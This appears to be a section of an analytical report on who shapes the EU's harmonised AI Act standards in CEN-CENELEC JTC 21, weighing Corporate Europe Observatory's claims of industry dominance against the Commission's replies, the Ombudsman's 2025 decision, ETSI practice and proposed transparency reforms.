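The most detailed criticism is *Bias baked in*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published in January 2025 after interviewing more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. One of its objections would apply even if JTC 21's membership were balanced. Harmonised standards used to deal with product safety, such as whether a toy burns easily, but the AI standards also deal with fundamental rights, which the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell describe as a first. A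 committee may therefore have to decide how much bias is tolerable, or when a risk to people's rights is "acceptable", which are normally questions for legislators and judges. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC told the Observatory that standards have some advantages for technical detail, but that private organisations should not decide about fundamental rights.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties raised the related problem that standards often prescribe steps rather than results. A company could therefore complete every required check for bias and still sell a system that discriminates. In the Ghent example, a standard could require the firm to test how its software ranks older applicants without limiting how much the software may disadvantage them.

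The Observatory also objects to the way JTC 21 recruits its experts. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has an office, and so place people in several delegations. One expert described participants from seven countries who gave much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them. The four EU-funded stakeholder organisations can join the discussions, but only national delegations can vote. Industry made up more than half of the national AI committees in France, the Netherlands and the UK, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit. Civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones.

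Large companies have a further advantage through ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. The Observatory found named editors for seven of those texts, and six of the editors represented companies.

The figures on national committees are fairly reliable because they come from lists that the national bodies publish. The accounts of coordinated lobbying come from interviews, several of them anonymous, and are good evidence that such lobbying happens but not of how often.

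### The case for industry's role

The European Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists, many of whom work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry still held the majority in JTC 21 and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that experts on fundamental rights, consumers and workers were clearly more numerous than in standards work for other safety laws.

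Some of these participants hold important positions. Small Business Standards (SBS) convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, according to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness with the consumer organisation ANEC as co-chair, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work. Other civil society groups, including 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, take part.

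The quality management standard, the only one cited so far, shows how hard it is to infer influence from job titles. SBS convenes the working group that produced it. SBS itself represents businesses, though small ones, and the Observatory reported that a Microsoft employee was JTC 21's editor for the subject.

EU money pays for much of the stakeholder organisations' work. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while SBS receives €1.65 million for specific projects. The total of about €4.2 million covers all their work on standards, from toys to construction products, and AI is only a small part. A Commission evaluation in 2025 found that EU funding offsets most of their costs, but that the length of the process and a shortage of skills still hold them back. Grants can pay for participation, but a company with several experts can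 still follow more drafts at once. Giorgi described gathering comments while attending meetings as a full-time job. A person from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents.

### Who takes part in JTC 21

The Observatory found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for profiles that mentioned JTC 21, then adding people whom other posts or conference pages described as members.

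| Group in the Observatory's count | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the registered membership at more than 200. It may also overrepresent consultants, who can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, whereas civil servants gain very little from doing so. The Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises membership online.

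The count also only weakly supports the claim that "Big Tech" dominates. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives (about 13 people, or 9% of the whole sample) worked for US companies, while more than half worked for European ones. The case for dominance by a few firms therefore depends mostly on what the interviewees said about resources and coordination.

JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched its own survey on 14 March 2025, asking experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that the public cannot access. The Commission did not report how many people answered or how the survey classified consultants.

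Both sides could be describing much the same committee and disagreeing only because they classify consultants differently. In the Observatory's sample, 65 people, or 45%, worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If all 24 consultants called themselves independent, the non-industry share would rise to 62%, and seven would be enough for a majority. This assumes that "everyone else" in the table would fit one of the survey's non-industry categories.

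A head count would be a poor measure of influence. An officer of one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A record of who proposed which text would be far more useful than a better survey, but the public has no access to one.

### Whether the drafting should be public

This dispute centres on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court established that harmonised standards form part of EU law and referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of their drafting. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Observatory argues that the same openness should apply to JTC 21. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and open up minutes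 and working documents.

The Commission's account of its role has changed. In January 2025 it told the Observatory that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it", although it could review the result. After the Ombudsman asked how this fitted with *James Elliott*, the Commission accepted that it was responsible for detailed monitoring. It still holds that the technical content is a matter for the standards bodies.

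The European Commission reads *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly, arguing that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes because they are not part of EU law before citation. It also says it must refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards through their national members.

The narrow reading of the ruling is reasonable, but European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court took no position on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. A different public interest, such as the effect of the standards on fundamental rights, could still justify disclosure.

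The commercial argument is also much weaker for affiliations than for drafts. Somebody who can read a draft for free may not buy the standard, but a list of the experts' employers can't replace the standard. The Commission objects to publishing names on data protection grounds. A table showing how many experts come from each type of organisation would avoid most of that problem.

CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct is less of an obstacle to publishing a membership list than the Observatory suggests. The Observatory quoted a rule against revealing other participants' identity or affiliation, but left out the part of the sentence that limits the rule to people who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes. The rule protects speakers from being quoted by name without their consent, and would not obviously stop CEN-CENELEC from publishing a list.

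Even the Commission has no full record of whom the experts work for. When the Observatory asked for their affiliations in May 2025, the department responsible replied that it held no such documents. The CEN-CENELEC platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission cannot easily check whether one company has people in several delegations.

### Whether the Commission's review corrects bias

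The Commission's main safeguard is its power to refuse to cite a standard. The Commission tested its review process in February 2025, when about a dozen officials, including Joint Research Centre staff, examined all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. These findings do not show whether industry influence caused the problems, although vague requirements can favour companies.

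The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for quality management, is better evidence about industry's influence. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committees told the Observatory that US companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. The Commission rejected it for Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation rather than to the people affected. Under the ISO approach, a company could have weighed harm to job applicants against its own profit.

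JTC 21's experts also objected, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. Industry therefore failed to get its preferred text adopted unchanged. But the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay. The mismatch was also unusually easy to spot, because ISO had already published the standard and the standard's definition of risk plainly differed from the Act's.

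A weak threshold in a standard that JTC 21 drafted itself would be harder to catch. The Commission's checklist covers consistency with EU law, clear wording and reproducible tests. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a draft that passes. Suppose two versions of a data standard both satisfy the Act, but one requires the Ghent firm to test for age bias every month and the other once a year. The Commission could cite either, so the choice would remain with the committee.

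The Commission is using its own staff to assess the draft AI standards. It used to rely on the consultancy EY to assess draft standards, but EY also has people in JTC 21, so the change removes one possible conflict of interest.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September, sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. In a letter of 30 April, Anjinho welcomed the detail of its answers but said important issues remained, particularly on transparency. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

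The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November, in which Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that the standards receive a "meaningful substantive review" before approval, and that the Commission is working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

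The Ombudsman's findings favour the Commission on the quality of its review. They are much weaker evidence about industry influence in JTC 21, because the Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The suggestions also support the Observatory's view that the process should be more open, but they do not oblige the Commission to adopt the rules the Observatory proposed.

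### How ETSI compares

Neither the Observatory nor the Ombudsman examined TC SAI, ETSI's AI security committee. ETSI is more open than JTC 21 in some respects. It publishes a list of its member organisations, even though it declared none in its 2024 register entry, and anyone can download its finished standards for free. The four stakeholder organisations, which cannot vote in CEN or CENELEC, can vote in ETSI, although large companies have many more votes each.

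ETSI's list of over 950 members does not show which of them send people to TC SAI. Most of the founders of TC SAI's predecessor in 2019 were companies, but the membership may have changed a great deal since then. The stakeholder organisations have a right to take part in ETSI's work, but that does not mean they regularly attend this committee. Because companies join ETSI directly, it could well have a higher proportion of company experts than JTC 21 and still be easier for outsiders to inspect.

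Industry influence matters less at ETSI for now, because complying with EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It would matter more if the Commission asked ETSI to draft some of the AI Act standards.

### Proposed remedies

The Observatory wants rules for JTC 21 similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, including balanced membership and published affiliations. The European Commission objects that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason to leave out the conflict-of-interest rule, but not to reject disclosure. Expert groups do admit registered interest representatives such as ETSI, and CEN and CENELEC could similarly let company experts take part if they disclose their employer or clients.

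Disclosure would not satisfy critics who think that private bodies should not decide questions of fundamental rights at all. Their objection is an argument for common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself under Article 41 of the AI Act. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would put a public institution in charge of the difficult choices, but the Commission would still need technical advice, and much of it would probably come from the same companies.

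On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add requirements on transparency and accountability. It would also guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law. Free access would bring CEN and CENELEC closer to ETSI's practice and give them less commercial reason to keep drafts confidential, because they would have fewer sales to protect.

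Other parts of the proposal could increase industry's influence. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, partly by using more specifications from outside the European system and letting other standards organisations contribute to urgent or specialised work. If companies dominate those organisations, the EU could end up using texts written with even less input from consumers or workers. In *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published on CEN-CENELEC's website, ANEC warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It also called for a permanent, multidisciplinary assessment team within the Commission.

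Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomes the aims of the Commission's proposal but calls for stronger representation of small firms. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, is more positive. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly.

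Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the current AI standards. The Commission could act sooner through its AI request, which already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. If the Commission extends or replaces the request when it expires, it could require those reports to be public and to give the number of experts from each type of organisation, with consultants listed separately.
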